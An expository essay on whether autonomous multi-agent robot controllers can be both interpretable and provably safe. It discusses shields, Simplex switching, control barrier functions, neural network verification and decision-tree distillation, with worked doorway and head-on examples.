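# Interpretability and safety guarantees in autonomous multi-agent control, and whether one architecture can deliver both

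## The two requirements and why neither implies the other

Multi-agent control is the branch of control engineering that deals with several machines, called agents, acting in the same surroundings at the same time, such as drones on a search, robots in a warehouse or driverless cars at a junction. An agent's state is the set of quantities that affect what happens next, usually its position, speed and heading. The joint state combines the states of all the agents. A policy is the rule, learned or written, that an agent uses to turn what it observes into an action.

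*Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls a team centralised when one computer gathers all the sensor data and decides for every agent, decentralised when each agent decides from its own sensors, and distributed when the agents also exchange messages. Outside the centralised case, an agent rarely knows the whole joint state, a limit called partial observation. *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Singh and colleagues, 2025) defines it formally for robots in tight spaces. Each robot observes its own full state but only the visible part of the state of the robots its sensors detect, such as position and velocity. It cannot observe another robot's preferred speed or heading.

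Engineers increasingly train policies instead of writing them. In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several policies improve at once by trial, error and reward in a shared, usually simulated environment. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) justify using machine learning in dangerous applications because nobody can program the function by hand and because a trained model can cope with situations absent from its training data. The drawback is that the policy is usually a neural network, a function with thousands to billions of numerical weights, whose neurons lack the names and meanings that variables have in ordinary software.

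People who live or work near a team of autonomous agents want assurance that it will not do certain harmful things, and they want to understand why it acts as it does. The word "trust" often covers both. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, for instance, hold that trust in a decision-making system requires both. But a safety guarantee is about a system's behaviour, while interpretability is about how its policy is written. Two policies that choose the same action in every state share every guarantee, even if one is short enough for a person to read and the other fills a disk.

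Two robots heading for a doorway wide enough for only one illustrate the difference between the two requirements. Chandra and colleagues classify such a doorway as a capacity-one resource and point out that the robots will collide unless one of them changes course.

### What a safety guarantee contains

A safety guarantee is a proved statement that a specification holds, or holds with at least a stated probability, under stated assumptions about the system and its surroundings.

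- The specification is the exact statement of what the system must or must not do. For the doorway: the two robots are never inside it at the same time.
- The model is a mathematical description of how the world responds to actions. Here time runs in steps, and each robot is approaching, waiting, in the doorway or through it. A robot always spends at least one step waiting before it enters.
- The assumptions are what the modeller takes on trust: the brakes work, the sensors detect the other robot, nobody shoves a robot from behind.
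- The proof is an argument or computation that covers every state the model can reach. When a computer does this by working through the model's states, the technique is model checking.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar scheme of specification, world model and verifier, but includes the assumptions in the world model. Listing them separately is useful because when a guarantee fails, the cause tends to be a false assumption. Garg and colleagues grade families of methods on whether they yield a safe policy under suitable assumptions and, separately, on whether those assumptions hold in practice. Constrained MARL, which writes safety limits into the training problem, passes the first test but fails the second. Shielding, which uses a component outside the policy to replace or correct unsafe actions, passes both.

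Guarantees also differ in strength. The strongest is that no reachable state of the model breaks the specification. A weaker kind bounds the probability of a violation. Rieder and colleagues define the risk of an action as the probability of breaking the specification within a fixed number of steps if the agent takes that action now and the safest available ones afterwards. An action counts as safe if its risk does not exceed the user's threshold. The threshold applies to each action separately, so the total risk over a whole journey can exceed it if the agent keeps taking permitted risks.

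Suppose that robot 2's sensor at the doorway misses a waiting robot 1 at most once in every thousand shared arrivals. A proof that assumes perfect sensing is then wrong about the world at most that often. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model errs with probability at most ε per step, a property proved over n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each shared arrival counts as a step, the probability of no collision over a hundred arrivals should be at least about 90 per cent. That is a poor guarantee for a building with a hundred shared arrivals a day, and it shows how quickly a small modelling error weakens a proof that a property always holds.

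Good behaviour in tests is weaker still, and is not a guarantee under the definition above. Dalrymple and colleagues consider an autonomous car that drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in. This record only weakly supports the conclusion that the car probably fails less than once per million miles, since a car that averages exactly one failure per million miles would still complete that distance without failing more than a third of the time. The conclusion also depends on road conditions staying the same. If human drivers get used to autonomous cars and begin to drive more aggressively around them, the test record no longer reflects the conditions the car faces.

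Safety in this technical sense means that something bad never happens. Garg and colleagues distinguish it from liveness, the requirement that something good eventually happens, such as each robot reaching its goal. Two robots that have run out of battery in front of the doorway satisfy the safety specification but not the liveness requirement.

### What makes a policy interpretable

An interpretable, or readable, policy is one whose own form lets a person work out what it will do and why. The usual example is a short decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the state and ends in an action. *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* (2025) sets two conditions for an explainable representation. The pieces a decision rests on must be small enough for human working memory, and the formalism must be simple enough for a reader to relate each decision to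 real states of the system.

An explanation is an account of a decision given to a person, whether or not the policy itself is readable. In *Interpretability requirements*, guidance from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, Ward allows the explanation to be either the model itself, if the model is transparent, or an approximate model built to stand in for it. An approximation can be wrong, so an explanation is called faithful only if it states what actually determined the decision.

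Suppose robot 2 stops short of the doorway and its display reads "giving way to robot 1". If robot 2 follows a written rule about giving way, the message is faithful. If robot 2 is instead driven by a neural network that has learned to stop at a strip of yellow floor tape, the same message is plausible but false. If somebody then removes the tape and the robot fails to stop, an engineer who believes the message will look for the fault in the wrong place.

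The three notions serve different people. A readable policy mostly helps those who build and certify the system. Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2021) list engineers who must implement a controller, authorities who must certify it and anyone debugging it in *dtControl 2.0*, which describes a tool that turns controllers into decision trees. In Ward's account, explanations of single decisions are for users during operation and investigators after an accident, while developers mainly need the global logic. Faithfulness matters to anyone who will act on the explanation, such as an accident investigator, but may matter less to a passenger who only wants reassurance.

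### Three controllers for one doorway

The empty-door rule, which tells each robot to "enter if the doorway is empty", is easy to understand. It is safe with one robot in the building, because there is no other robot to collide with. It also works when two robots arrive one after the other, so tests with staggered arrivals would always pass and miss the problem. If both robots are waiting at the same step, both observe an empty doorway, enter, and collide, even though neither broke the rule and no engineer misread it.

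Suppose a table replaces the rule. Each robot has 20 possible positions and 3 possible speeds, which makes 60 states per robot and 3,600 joint states (a third robot would make it 216,000). For every joint state, the table lists a move for each robot. A program checks that each entry's moves do not put both robots in the doorway and that they lead to a joint state whose own entry is confirmed. By induction, robots that start in a confirmed state never collide, provided that the model is right and each robot has access to the full joint state, for instance through a central computer. This is a formal safety guarantee, but the table is hard to interpret. Although a person can look up the moves for any joint state, she cannot tell from the 3,600 entries which robot generally goes first, or why.

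Lookup tables for real control problems can be too large to read. Ashok and colleagues describe a cruise-control problem in which a car must never hit the car in front while keeping the gap small. Uppaal Stratego, a program that computes controllers from a model, returned a safe controller as a lookup table of 300,000 lines and 418 megabytes. A standard tree-building algorithm reduced it to a tree of 987 nodes, still too many to explain. The researchers then supplied tests derived from the equations of motion, and a tree of 11 nodes represented a controller that performed optimally and left every safe choice open. The difficulty therefore came from the table format, since safe control of the car could also be written in a readable form.

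The third controller, the priority rule, is "enter if the doorway is empty and no lower-numbered robot is waiting". It is one clause longer than the empty-door rule, and a short proof shows that two robots can never be in the doorway together. If they were, there would be a first step at which this happened. If one robot was already inside before that step, the other entered an occupied doorway, which the rule forbids. If both entered at that step, both had been waiting, so the higher-numbered one entered while a lower-numbered robot was waiting, which the rule also forbids. The same proof works for more than two robots, as long as each has a different number.

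The proof depends on each robot detecting the other. If a wall prevents robot 2 from detecting that robot 1 is waiting on the far side, robot 2 follows the priority rule into the same collision that the empty-door rule produced. Chandra and colleagues count blocked views among the typical features of such encounters, so the assumption matters in practice.

The number in the rule also breaks ties. Without it, the rule would be "enter if the doorway is empty and no other robot is waiting". That rule is just as readable, and the same proof shows that it is safe, but two robots that arrive together will each wait for the other forever. Chandra and colleagues warn that robots in identical positions with identical information can end in deadlock or oscillation unless some mechanism breaks the symmetry. Numbering is one such mechanism. *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation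 in Social Mini-Games* (2023) uses another, in which one of two robots with nearly equal speeds accelerates just enough to clear the doorway before the other arrives. Even with numbering, robot 2 will wait indefinitely if robot 1 breaks down at the door.

Neither readability nor safety implies the other, since the empty-door rule is readable but unsafe and the checked table is safe but unreadable. The two are compatible, because the priority rule has both.

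Some safety engineers would still dispute that a system can be guaranteed safe without being understood. Borg (2019), in *Explainability First!*, bases this objection on certification. A developer of driving software has to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the system is adequately safe in its context, and assessors expect to trace each safety requirement to the piece of software that fulfils it. When the trace ends in a network with hundreds of millions of weights, they have nothing to inspect. Borg concludes that somebody must first explain why the network is safe.

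Dalrymple and colleagues take the opposite position on the policy itself. They argue that if the verifier and the world model establish that the specification holds, the guarantee stands "even if the AI system remains uninterpretable". I think the two positions are closer than they look, because Borg is writing about networks that recognise objects in camera images. Nobody has a formal specification of "recognise every pedestrian", so no proof is available and we have to rely on explanation instead.

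The model must not stay opaque. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model, ideally, to be interpretable so that people can judge whether it is correct. In the cruise-control case, the 11-node tree was so easy to follow that Ashok and colleagues used it to find a bug in the original model of the two cars. Checking against that model could not have revealed the bug, because the check assumes the model is correct.

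### Reading each policy and understanding the team

To find the failure in the empty-door rule, a reader has to imagine two robots following the rule at once, in a particular joint state, and work out what happens next, because the text of any single robot's policy does not show the failure.

Garg and colleagues make the corresponding distinction between local and global specifications. Avoiding a fixed obstacle is a local property because it can be checked from a single robot's state. Avoiding other robots is a global property because it requires every pair of robots to stay a minimum safe distance apart, which can't be checked from any one robot's state. Someone who has read and understood every robot's policy therefore still has to work out how the policies interact to determine whether the robots will collide.

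A harmless case from San Francisco shows professionals being surprised in this way. In August 2024 the Los Angeles Times reported that Waymo robotaxis parked in a lot beside an apartment building had been honking at one another at all hours for two weeks (*Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking*). One neighbour told CBS News that the honking peaked at about four in the morning (*Waymo's driverless cars honk at each other, waking neighbors*). Waymo traced the noise to a feature meant to prevent low-speed collisions, which makes a car honk if another reverses too close to it.

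Anyone can understand that rule, and it worked well on city streets. But in a lot full of manoeuvring Waymo cars, every car could make its neighbours honk. According to *Waymo Self-Driving Taxis Get Software Update, Silences Honking* (IoT World Today), the company admitted that it "didn't quite anticipate" how often this would happen in its own lots, and fixed it with a software update. The only harm was some people's lost sleep, and the episode is weak evidence about driving policies in general. But the engineers who wrote the feature presumably understood it better than any regulator or passenger will understand a robot's policy, and they still did not foresee the joint behaviour.

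### What each requirement asks of an architecture

A guarantee needs a formal model and behaviour bounded tightly enough for a proof to cover. The model can leave out a great deal. Rieder and colleagues note that shields scale because engineers compute them from only the safety-relevant fragment of the environment. For the doorway, that fragment includes positions and occupancy but not the colour of the walls or the parcels on board. Bounding the behaviour is harder when a neural network chooses the actions. Bensalem and colleagues report that existing methods for verifying networks are limited in how many neurons they can handle or how many inputs may vary. The alternative is to restrict the network to actions that a separate component has cleared.

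Interpretability requires both a small form and inputs that mean something to the reader. Ashok and colleagues give the example of a program that stores colour as red = 0, blue = 1, green = 2. A tree that tests whether "colour ≤ 2" is compact, but hardly anyone could explain it. The same is true of a shallow tree that tests the brightness of single camera pixels. A small policy with meaningful inputs can still perform poorly. When Ashok and colleagues forced the cruise controller to commit to a single action wherever it could, the tree shrank to 3 nodes and only allowed the car to brake down to its minimum speed. That controller is safe and completely transparent, but too limited to be useful.

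Provers and readers both benefit from a model with a few well-named variables, but their needs conflict over rare cases. A proof has to cover every case the model can reach, while a reader is better off without most of them. *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) gives an example on a small grid, where a robot must reach a repair site without touching an obstacle and has a 10 per cent chance of sliding south on each move. A decision tree that reproduces the optimal controller exactly takes 33 nodes. Leaving out states the robot never reaches cuts it to 21 without changing the robot's behaviour.

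If the user accepts a loss of at most 0.001 in the probability of success, 5 nodes are enough, and the policy amounts to "go up to the edge, go right to the edge, go down". The short version sometimes slides into an obstacle that the long one would have avoided. Here it is possible to prove how much safety is lost by shortening the policy. Without such a proof, the paper warns, leaving out a single crucial case can make the controller incorrect. It adds that explainability may itself become a legal requirement, which would rule out simply keeping the long version.

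Researchers propose five ways to build a system that meets both requirements. The first guarantees the behaviour and leaves the policy opaque. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for teams by letting learned policies choose only from certified lists of actions. The second makes the policy a short tree or program that people can read and a computer can prove safe. The third divides the controller into a layer that reasons in understandable steps and a lower layer that carries the guarantee, much like the multilevel design for hospital robots in *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* (2025). Rieder and colleagues represent the fourth, which derives both the guarantee and the explanations from the same formal model. The fifth trains a single policy for both from the start instead of adding a filter or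 a readable copy afterwards.

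## Guaranteeing behaviour while the policy stays opaque

Many safety engineers see no need to understand a learned policy as long as they understand the shield, also called a safety filter, between the policy and the motors. The safety proof is about the shield, so it covers any action that any policy could propose.

This matters in practice because engineers often retrain networks. Anyone who understood the old network has to start again with the new one, but the proof about the filter still applies. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) proves that, under its assumptions, filtered vehicles avoid collisions even on road maps absent from the policy's training. The policy only affects how efficiently the vehicles drive. *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical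 Systems* (Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021) borrows from computer security the idea of a sandbox, a closed environment for running untrusted programs. Its filter is meant to contain even a malicious controller, whose accompanying explanations nobody should rely on.

Rewarding a policy for safe behaviour is a poor substitute for guaranteeing it. In *MAMPS*, Zhang, Bastani and Kumar (2019) trained simulated robots to reach goals and penalised every collision. With four robots and four obstacles, a given robot still collided in more than half of the episodes. The researchers blame the huge number of possible configurations, which training cannot cover. A person trying to understand the network would face the same number of configurations.

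People still have to understand the filter, the backup behaviour and the model of how the robots move. But the backup behaviour can be as simple as "brake as hard as possible", and anyone can check a braking distance on a test track. The argument for opaque policies is that people should focus on understanding the small part of the system where understanding is useful.

### Switching to a verified backup

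Lui Sha and colleagues devised the Simplex architecture, which pairs two controllers (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, *Neural Simplex Architecture*, 2019). The advanced controller performs well, but nobody has verified it. The baseline controller may perform worse, but engineers have proved that it keeps the system safe when it starts from any state in a set called the recoverable region. At every time step, a decision module predicts the state that the advanced controller's action would lead to. If that state is in the recoverable region, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the baseline controller takes over while it can still keep the system safe.

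Suppose two heavily loaded warehouse robots drive straight at each other at 1 m/s each and must stay at least 1 m apart. The baseline controller brakes. A robot with speed v and maximum deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. If these robots can brake at only 0.2 m/s², each needs 2.5 m. At this speed they are recoverable if they are at least 6 m apart, which is 5 m for stopping plus the required 1 m. At 6.1 m, with time steps of 0.1 s, one more step at full speed would bring them to 5.9 m, so the decision module must switch to the baseline controller now.

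In the original design, the baseline controller keeps control permanently after a switch, which is safe but ends the mission. Phan and colleagues add rules for switching back to the network. One rule simulates the network for a number of steps and returns control to it only if it would not trigger another switch in that time. The choice of rule affects performance but not safety, because the decision module keeps checking every action.

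They also retrain the network while the baseline controller is in control. In a test on an inverted pendulum, they trained some networks by silently replacing each unrecoverable action with a safe one, and others by penalising it. When run from 1,000 random starting states, the networks trained with silent replacement proposed an unrecoverable action every time, while those trained with penalties never did. So a filter can make a system safe while the policy behind it remains dangerous, and removing the filter would then make the system unsafe.

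Simplex is usually criticised for switching to its backup controller too early. Zhong and colleagues note that the original method describes the recoverable region as an ellipse, which tends to be much smaller than necessary. Later versions enlarge the region by calculating which states the system can reach. In exchange, the backup only keeps the system safe and no longer tries to finish the task.

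### Simulating the backup at every step

For a team of robots among obstacles, computing the whole recoverable region in advance is often impractical, because the computation has to cover every combination of positions and speeds. Model predictive shielding instead checks only the next state while the robots are running. It simulates the backup behaviour from that state and checks whether the robots stop without hitting anything.

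MAMPS, short for multi-agent model predictive shielding, extends this to teams. Its safety proof uses three kinds of state:

- A state is safe if every robot keeps the required distance from the others and from the obstacles.
- A state is stable if it is safe and all the robots are at rest, since they can stay there indefinitely.
- A state is recoverable if braking from it leads to a stable state through safe states only.

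The proof is an induction that does not depend on how the policy chooses its actions. Suppose the current state is recoverable. If the simulation shows that the proposed actions lead to another recoverable state, the robots carry them out. Otherwise, all the robots can brake, which leads safely to rest because the current state is recoverable. After the first step of braking, the remainder of that path still leads safely to rest, so the next state is also recoverable. Robots that start at rest in a safe state therefore never leave the recoverable states, all of which are safe.

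Braking the whole team whenever one robot is in danger would be wasteful, so MAMPS searches for a combination in which only some robots brake. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three robots side by side. The middle robot is about to hit an obstacle, so the algorithm switches it to braking. The robot on the right would then hit the middle one, so the algorithm switches the right one to braking too. The simulation then succeeds, and the robot on the left can keep following its learned policy.

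Trying every combination of braking robots would take up to 2ᴺ simulations for N robots, or over a million for 20. MAMPS instead switches robots to braking in rounds. If the simulation still fails and MAMPS finds no new robots to switch, the whole team brakes. This takes at most N + 1 simulations, though it may brake more robots than necessary.

MAMPS was tested over 500 simulated episodes in each setting, with three or four robots and three or four obstacles. At each check, MAMPS simulated up to 120 steps of 0.025 s ahead, or 3 s, exactly long enough for a robot to stop from top speed. No robot collided in any episode. The robots also reached their goals far more often than under the shield that brakes every robot at once, about ten times as often in many settings. With three robots, the success rate nearly matched that of the unshielded policy. With four, it fell well short, probably because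 the robots got in one another's way more often and kept braking.

### Limiting how fast the margin may shrink

A control barrier function filter works with a margin h, a function of the state that is zero or more wherever the system is safe. The filter permits h to shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left of it:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

Here γ is a decay rate chosen by the engineer. When h is large, the robots can move freely. When h reaches zero, it cannot decrease further, so a system that starts safe stays safe. *HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2025) gives the formal definition, which allows other increasing functions in place of γh. The guarantee depends on having at least one available action that satisfies the inequality in every safe state. If the policy's action violates the inequality, the filter chooses the closest action that satisfies it.

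Take two robots approaching head-on again, this time 3 m apart, and suppose for now that they can change speed instantly. They must stay at least 1 m apart, so let h = d² − 1, where d is the distance in metres, and let γ be 1 per second. If the robots close in at a combined speed c, then h changes at a rate of −2dc. The condition becomes 2dc ≤ d² − 1, or

c ≤ (d² − 1)/(2d)

At 3 m, h is 8 and the closing speed may be at most 8/6 = 1.33 m/s. If each policy commands 1 m/s, the robots would close at 2 m/s, which is too fast. The smallest correction slows each of them to 0.67 m/s. The limit tightens as they approach:

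| Distance (m) | h | Highest closing speed (m/s) | Speed of each robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.24 | 16.9 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 3.00 | 8.00 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 2.00 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 1.50 | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 1.10 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The filter does nothing when the robots are more than 4.24 m apart. If they start 3 m apart and always drive at the limit, h equals 8e⁻ᵗ after t seconds. They are 1.5 m apart after about 1.9 s and within 3 cm of the minimum distance after 5 s, but never reach it.

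They also never get past each other. Each policy keeps commanding "forward" and the filter keeps reducing the speed, so the robots end up almost motionless, face to face. A sidestep would let them pass, but the filter doesn't produce one. When two robots are exactly head-on, a small sideways movement leaves the distance between them practically unchanged and does nothing to satisfy the inequality, so the smallest correction is always to slow down. The robots satisfy the safety specification forever but may never reach their goals.

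Something outside the barrier condition has to break the tie, such as the numbering or the slight acceleration that resolves the doorway problem. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) still lists deadlock and feasibility as open problems for filters that strictly enforce barrier conditions. Feasibility is the more dangerous of the two.

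### When the brakes are too weak for the filter

Feasibility means that the filter can always find an action that satisfies its condition. This held in the head-on example because the robots could change speed instantly. If their braking is again limited to 0.2 m/s², the guarantee fails. The filter does not intervene until the robots are 4.24 m apart, when they have 3.24 m left before the minimum distance but need 5 m to stop.

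Xu and colleagues found the same fault in filters for simulated cars. They took ten policies that drove fast and collided often, and tested them behind various filters at a roundabout and an intersection, with 60 one-minute runs per filter. A run lost its guarantee if at any step the simulated braking manoeuvre would have violated a safety margin.

| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that lost the guarantee | Switches to backup braking per 1,000 vehicle-steps |
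|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 of 60 | – |
| One-step barrier condition, exact vehicle shapes | 0.61 | 60 of 60 | – |
| Safest one-step filter from earlier work | 0.25 | 60 of 60 | – |
| Barrier condition along a backup manoeuvre of fixed length | 0 | 14 of 60 | 3.3 |
| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 0 of 60 | 65.7 |
| Xu and colleagues' filter | 0 | 0 of 60 | 3.3 |

Every collision with a one-step filter came after a step at which no permitted control satisfied the filter's condition. Extending the lookahead until the vehicles could stop helped, but modelling their geometry better did not. Vehicles collided more often with the filter that used their exact shapes than with some of the cruder filters.

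The new filter combines the barrier condition with the idea behind model predictive shielding. It simulates every vehicle braking to a standstill along its route, takes the smallest margin along the way, and limits how fast that margin may shrink from one step to the next. Full braking always satisfies this limit, so the filter always has an acceptable control available. With the loosest setting of the decay rate, the condition is identical to the check in model predictive shielding. When an action fails the check, shielding switches to the backup, here full braking, while the new filter looks for the closest acceptable control and so rarely has to brake fully. Each car runs its own copy of the filter.

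In these runs, the filters that eliminated collisions increased the number of vehicles reaching their destinations from 0.87 to about 1.2 per second, because cars no longer crashed and had to start again.

Readers also can't always tell from a published guarantee whether a barrier function meets the formal definition or only appears to. Ahmad and colleagues state that their method guarantees safety during training and deployment, and report success and safety rates of at least 95 per cent in simulated traffic. Because a theorem of this kind covers every moment of every run, any collision in the remaining runs would mean that the simulation broke one of the theorem's conditions. Feasibility would be the first condition to check.

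### Proving something about the network itself

One can also skip the filter and prove a property of the opaque network directly. The classic test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It takes the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft and either advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right or reports that there is no conflict. The advice originally came from a large lookup table, which researchers compressed into 45 small neural networks.

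In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues presented a program that could verify these networks. Each has 300 hidden neurons of a type called ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Once you fix which neurons have positive inputs, the network reduces to linear equations and inequalities, which computers solve easily. But 300 neurons allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Reluplex delays fixing each neuron until the calculation requires it, and can often rule out vast numbers of combinations at once. It proved that most of the networks never output "no conflict" within a certain range of situations where an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. It found counterexamples to some other properties.

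These proofs didn't require anyone to interpret the neurons, but each concerns one piece of advice in one situation. To conclude that two aircraft never collide, you also need a model of how they move during the whole encounter and a proof that the successive pieces of advice keep them apart.

Later tools accept more kinds of network. In *Learning Verified Safe Neural Network Controllers for Multi-Agent Path Finding*, Zhang, Li and colleagues used one called Marabou to verify a barrier function for drones. They trained two networks together, one to steer and one to calculate h. Marabou could not process the barrier network, so they trained a simpler copy and verified the copy. Whenever Marabou found a state that the copy misjudged, they retrained the original network on that state.

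This worked well as a way of finding errors. In a simulation of 32 drones on a map with random obstacles, the drones spent 99 per cent of the time outside the danger zone around obstacles and other drones, compared with 90 per cent without the verification step. Over the same number of retraining rounds, counterexamples from Marabou also improved safety more than errors found by random sampling did.

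The guarantee is weak. The best copy agreed only moderately with the original about which states were unsafe, scoring 0.69 on a measure where 1 is perfect, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the copying may weaken the guarantee. The properties they gave Marabou also cover only whether h has the right sign in safe and dangerous states, not the limit on how fast h may shrink, which is the condition that keeps a system safe over time. Checking that condition would require the equations of motion, which the method treats as unknown.

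The team's method also had no collisions in 20 simulated outdoor trials with ten drones, while the other methods collided in 10 to 55 per cent of theirs. Twenty trials are few, though, and the caution about the autonomous car's million miles applies here too.

### What a filter's record can explain

A filter can keep an exact record of its interventions, so critics are partly wrong to object that the behaviour of a system like this cannot be explained. In the head-on example, an entry might read "commanded 1.00 m/s, applied 0.67 m/s, active constraint: distance to robot 2". This faithfully explains why the robot slowed down, because the listed constraint changed the speed. A shield can likewise record which other robot the simulation predicted a collision with, and at which step.

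The record also helps investigators after an accident. If it shows that the filter ran as designed, they can test the filter's assumptions one by one, such as the strength of the brakes or the timing of messages, without analysing the network's internals.

But the entry does not show why the policy was driving at robot 2. It may have been heading for a charging station behind the robot, or it may have learned something absurd. When the filter does not intervene, the only thing to record is that the action was permitted, so the record explains less as the policy gets better at avoiding interventions. In one of their experiments, Xu and colleagues further trained their policies with the filter running. Afterwards, the filter changed only 6.1 per cent of the policies' actions, which left the other 93.9 per cent with no reason on record.

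The policy's opacity becomes a problem when its behaviour is safe but objectionable. Xu and colleagues replaced 1,264 recorded human-driven vehicles at a German roundabout with simulated ones under their filtered policies. The simulated vehicles covered 115 km without a collision, and the median travel time fell from 12.0 to 10.3 s. Most of the saving came from entering the roundabout sooner. Human drivers tended to give way to a circulating car that would arrive within 3.9 s, whereas the policies gave way only if it would arrive within about 1.4 s. In one case, a car already on the roundabout had to brake from 8.8 to about 3 m/s to let another in.

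The filter permitted this because its specification contains no right-of-way rule. Its record could not have shown that the policies had learned to push in. The researchers discovered this by fitting a statistical curve to thousands of metres of driving, which describes the behaviour but doesn't explain why the policies produce it. Somebody could add a right-of-way rule to the specification, but only after noticing that it was missing.

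### A guarantee is only as good as the model

A more serious objection is that the proof applies only to a model of the robots, so a filter with a correct proof can still fail if one number in the model is wrong. The loaded robots in the earlier example start braking 6 m apart. If the floor is wet and they can brake at only 0.15 m/s² instead of 0.2, they will still be closing at 1 m/s when they reach the minimum distance.

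Engineers usually handle this by assuming pessimistic values. If they had assumed 0.15 m/s² from the start, the robots would have begun to brake at about 7.7 m and stopped in time, but they would also brake unnecessarily early on dry floors. For uncertainty that varies from moment to moment, Zhong and colleagues add random noise to the model and guarantee a probability of meeting the specification. One of their examples is a car following another whose speed changes unpredictably. The computation needed to build such a filter grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so they also provide a way to build it from a simplified model.

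Defenders of opaque policies can fairly reply that every safety proof needs a model, even a proof about a policy short enough to read, and that engineers have measured braking distances for a century, while nobody knows how to measure whether a network has understood a junction. This argument supports assumptions about brakes well, but gives much weaker support to assumptions about other people. Xu and colleagues assume that every vehicle runs the filter and broadcasts its position and route reliably and without delay. Pedestrians don't run the filter or broadcast a route. For the comparison with human drivers, Xu and colleagues used only stretches of the recording that contained just cars and vans.

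Their proof also covers only the instants when the filter makes a decision, which are 0.1 s apart. At the speed limit of 50 km/h, a car travels about 1.4 m between two decisions, and the filter maintains a clearance of 10 cm between vehicles. The simulated cars moved according to the same equations the filter uses for its predictions. The absence of collisions is therefore good evidence that the mathematics and the code are right, but little evidence that the equations describe a real car on a real road. The researchers plan to test that in their laboratory.

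## Making the policy readable so that it can be proved

If the roundabout policies had been short decision trees, their tendency to push into traffic would have appeared as a test such as "next circulating car more than 1.4 s away?", and an engineer could have objected before the first simulated drive. Supporters of readable policies therefore want to replace the network instead of constraining its actions. They argue that this would provide both interpretability and safety guarantees, because the structure that lets a person follow a policy also lets a computer check it.

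The argument has a sound mathematical basis. A decision tree divides the set of states into boxes, one for each leaf, and takes the same action everywhere inside a box. A solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all be true at once, then has to consider only one case per box. A tree of 31 nodes has 15 tests and 16 leaves, so there are 16 cases per time step, compared with up to 2³⁰⁰ for an ACAS Xu network.

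The same boxes also help engineers, because each decision follows from a single path of tests. If the solver finds a state in which the tree fails, they can trace the path to the faulty leaf and correct it there. To correct a network, they have to retrain it, which may change its behaviour elsewhere.

### Copying a network into a tree

Trees are hard to train by reward. Reinforcement learning usually improves a policy through many tiny adjustments, but a tiny change to a threshold in a tree mostly has no effect at all. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, therefore train a network first and then train a tree to imitate it, which is an example of distillation. Their algorithm, VIPER, works in rounds:

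1. Run the simulation with the current tree in control and record the states it passes through. In the first round, the network is in control.
2. Label each recorded state with the action the network would take, and add these examples to those from earlier rounds.
3. Weight each state by how much the worst action would cost there.
4. Draw a new sample in which states appear in proportion to their weights, and fit a tree to it.
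5. Repeat, and at the end keep the tree that performed best.

The tree has to be in control because its mistakes lead to states that the network would never visit, so examples from the network's own runs would not show how to recover from those mistakes.

The weight of a state s is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect after taking action a and following the network from then on, V(s) is the total reward to expect from following the network straight away, and the minimum is over all actions. Suppose a robot in an empty hall can steer left, right or straight ahead, and each action is worth 9. The weight is 9 − 9 = 0, so the state drops out of the sample and the tree is free to do anything there. At a doorway that another robot is about to enter, waiting is worth 10 and entering is worth 0. The weight is 10, and this state appears ten times as often as one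 with a weight of 1.

When a network outputs a probability for each action instead of a value, VIPER uses the logarithm of that probability as Q. The weight then reflects how improbable the network's least likely action is, which may not match how much worse that action's outcome would be.

The weights matter because fidelity, the share of states in which the tree and the network choose the same action, can be misleading. Bastani and colleagues construct a corridor with a prize of, say, 30 behind a side exit near the left end and one of 29.5 at the right end. The network goes left and takes the exit. A policy of always going left matches it at every step but the last, misses the exit and gets nothing. A policy of always going right gets 29.5, even though it differs from the network at almost every step.

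Concentrating on critical states also makes the trees smaller. To play the Atari game Pong perfectly, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes, while the same procedure without the weights needed 7,967.

### What solvers proved about the copies

The most complete proof by Bastani and colleagues concerns a toy version of Pong. A ball bounces without friction in a field 30 units wide and 20 high, and the policy moves a paddle 8 units long along the bottom edge. The specification requires the paddle to be under the ball whenever the ball reaches the bottom. Since a game can go on forever, the researchers used the solver to check that a ball starting in the upper half of the field always returns there within 40 steps. If this holds from every starting state in the upper half, it also holds after each return, so the policy never loses.

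The proof needs the exact equations of motion and a minimum vertical speed for the ball. Within each box of the tree, the next state is a linear function of the current one, so the proof reduces to linear inequalities, which the solver Z3 handles well.

The 31-node tree had played perfectly in tests, but Z3 found a game it could lose. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle swings back and forth and may miss it. After studying this case, the researchers found that they could fix the problem either by adding a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in the problematic region or by lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9. After each repair, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the policy never loses.

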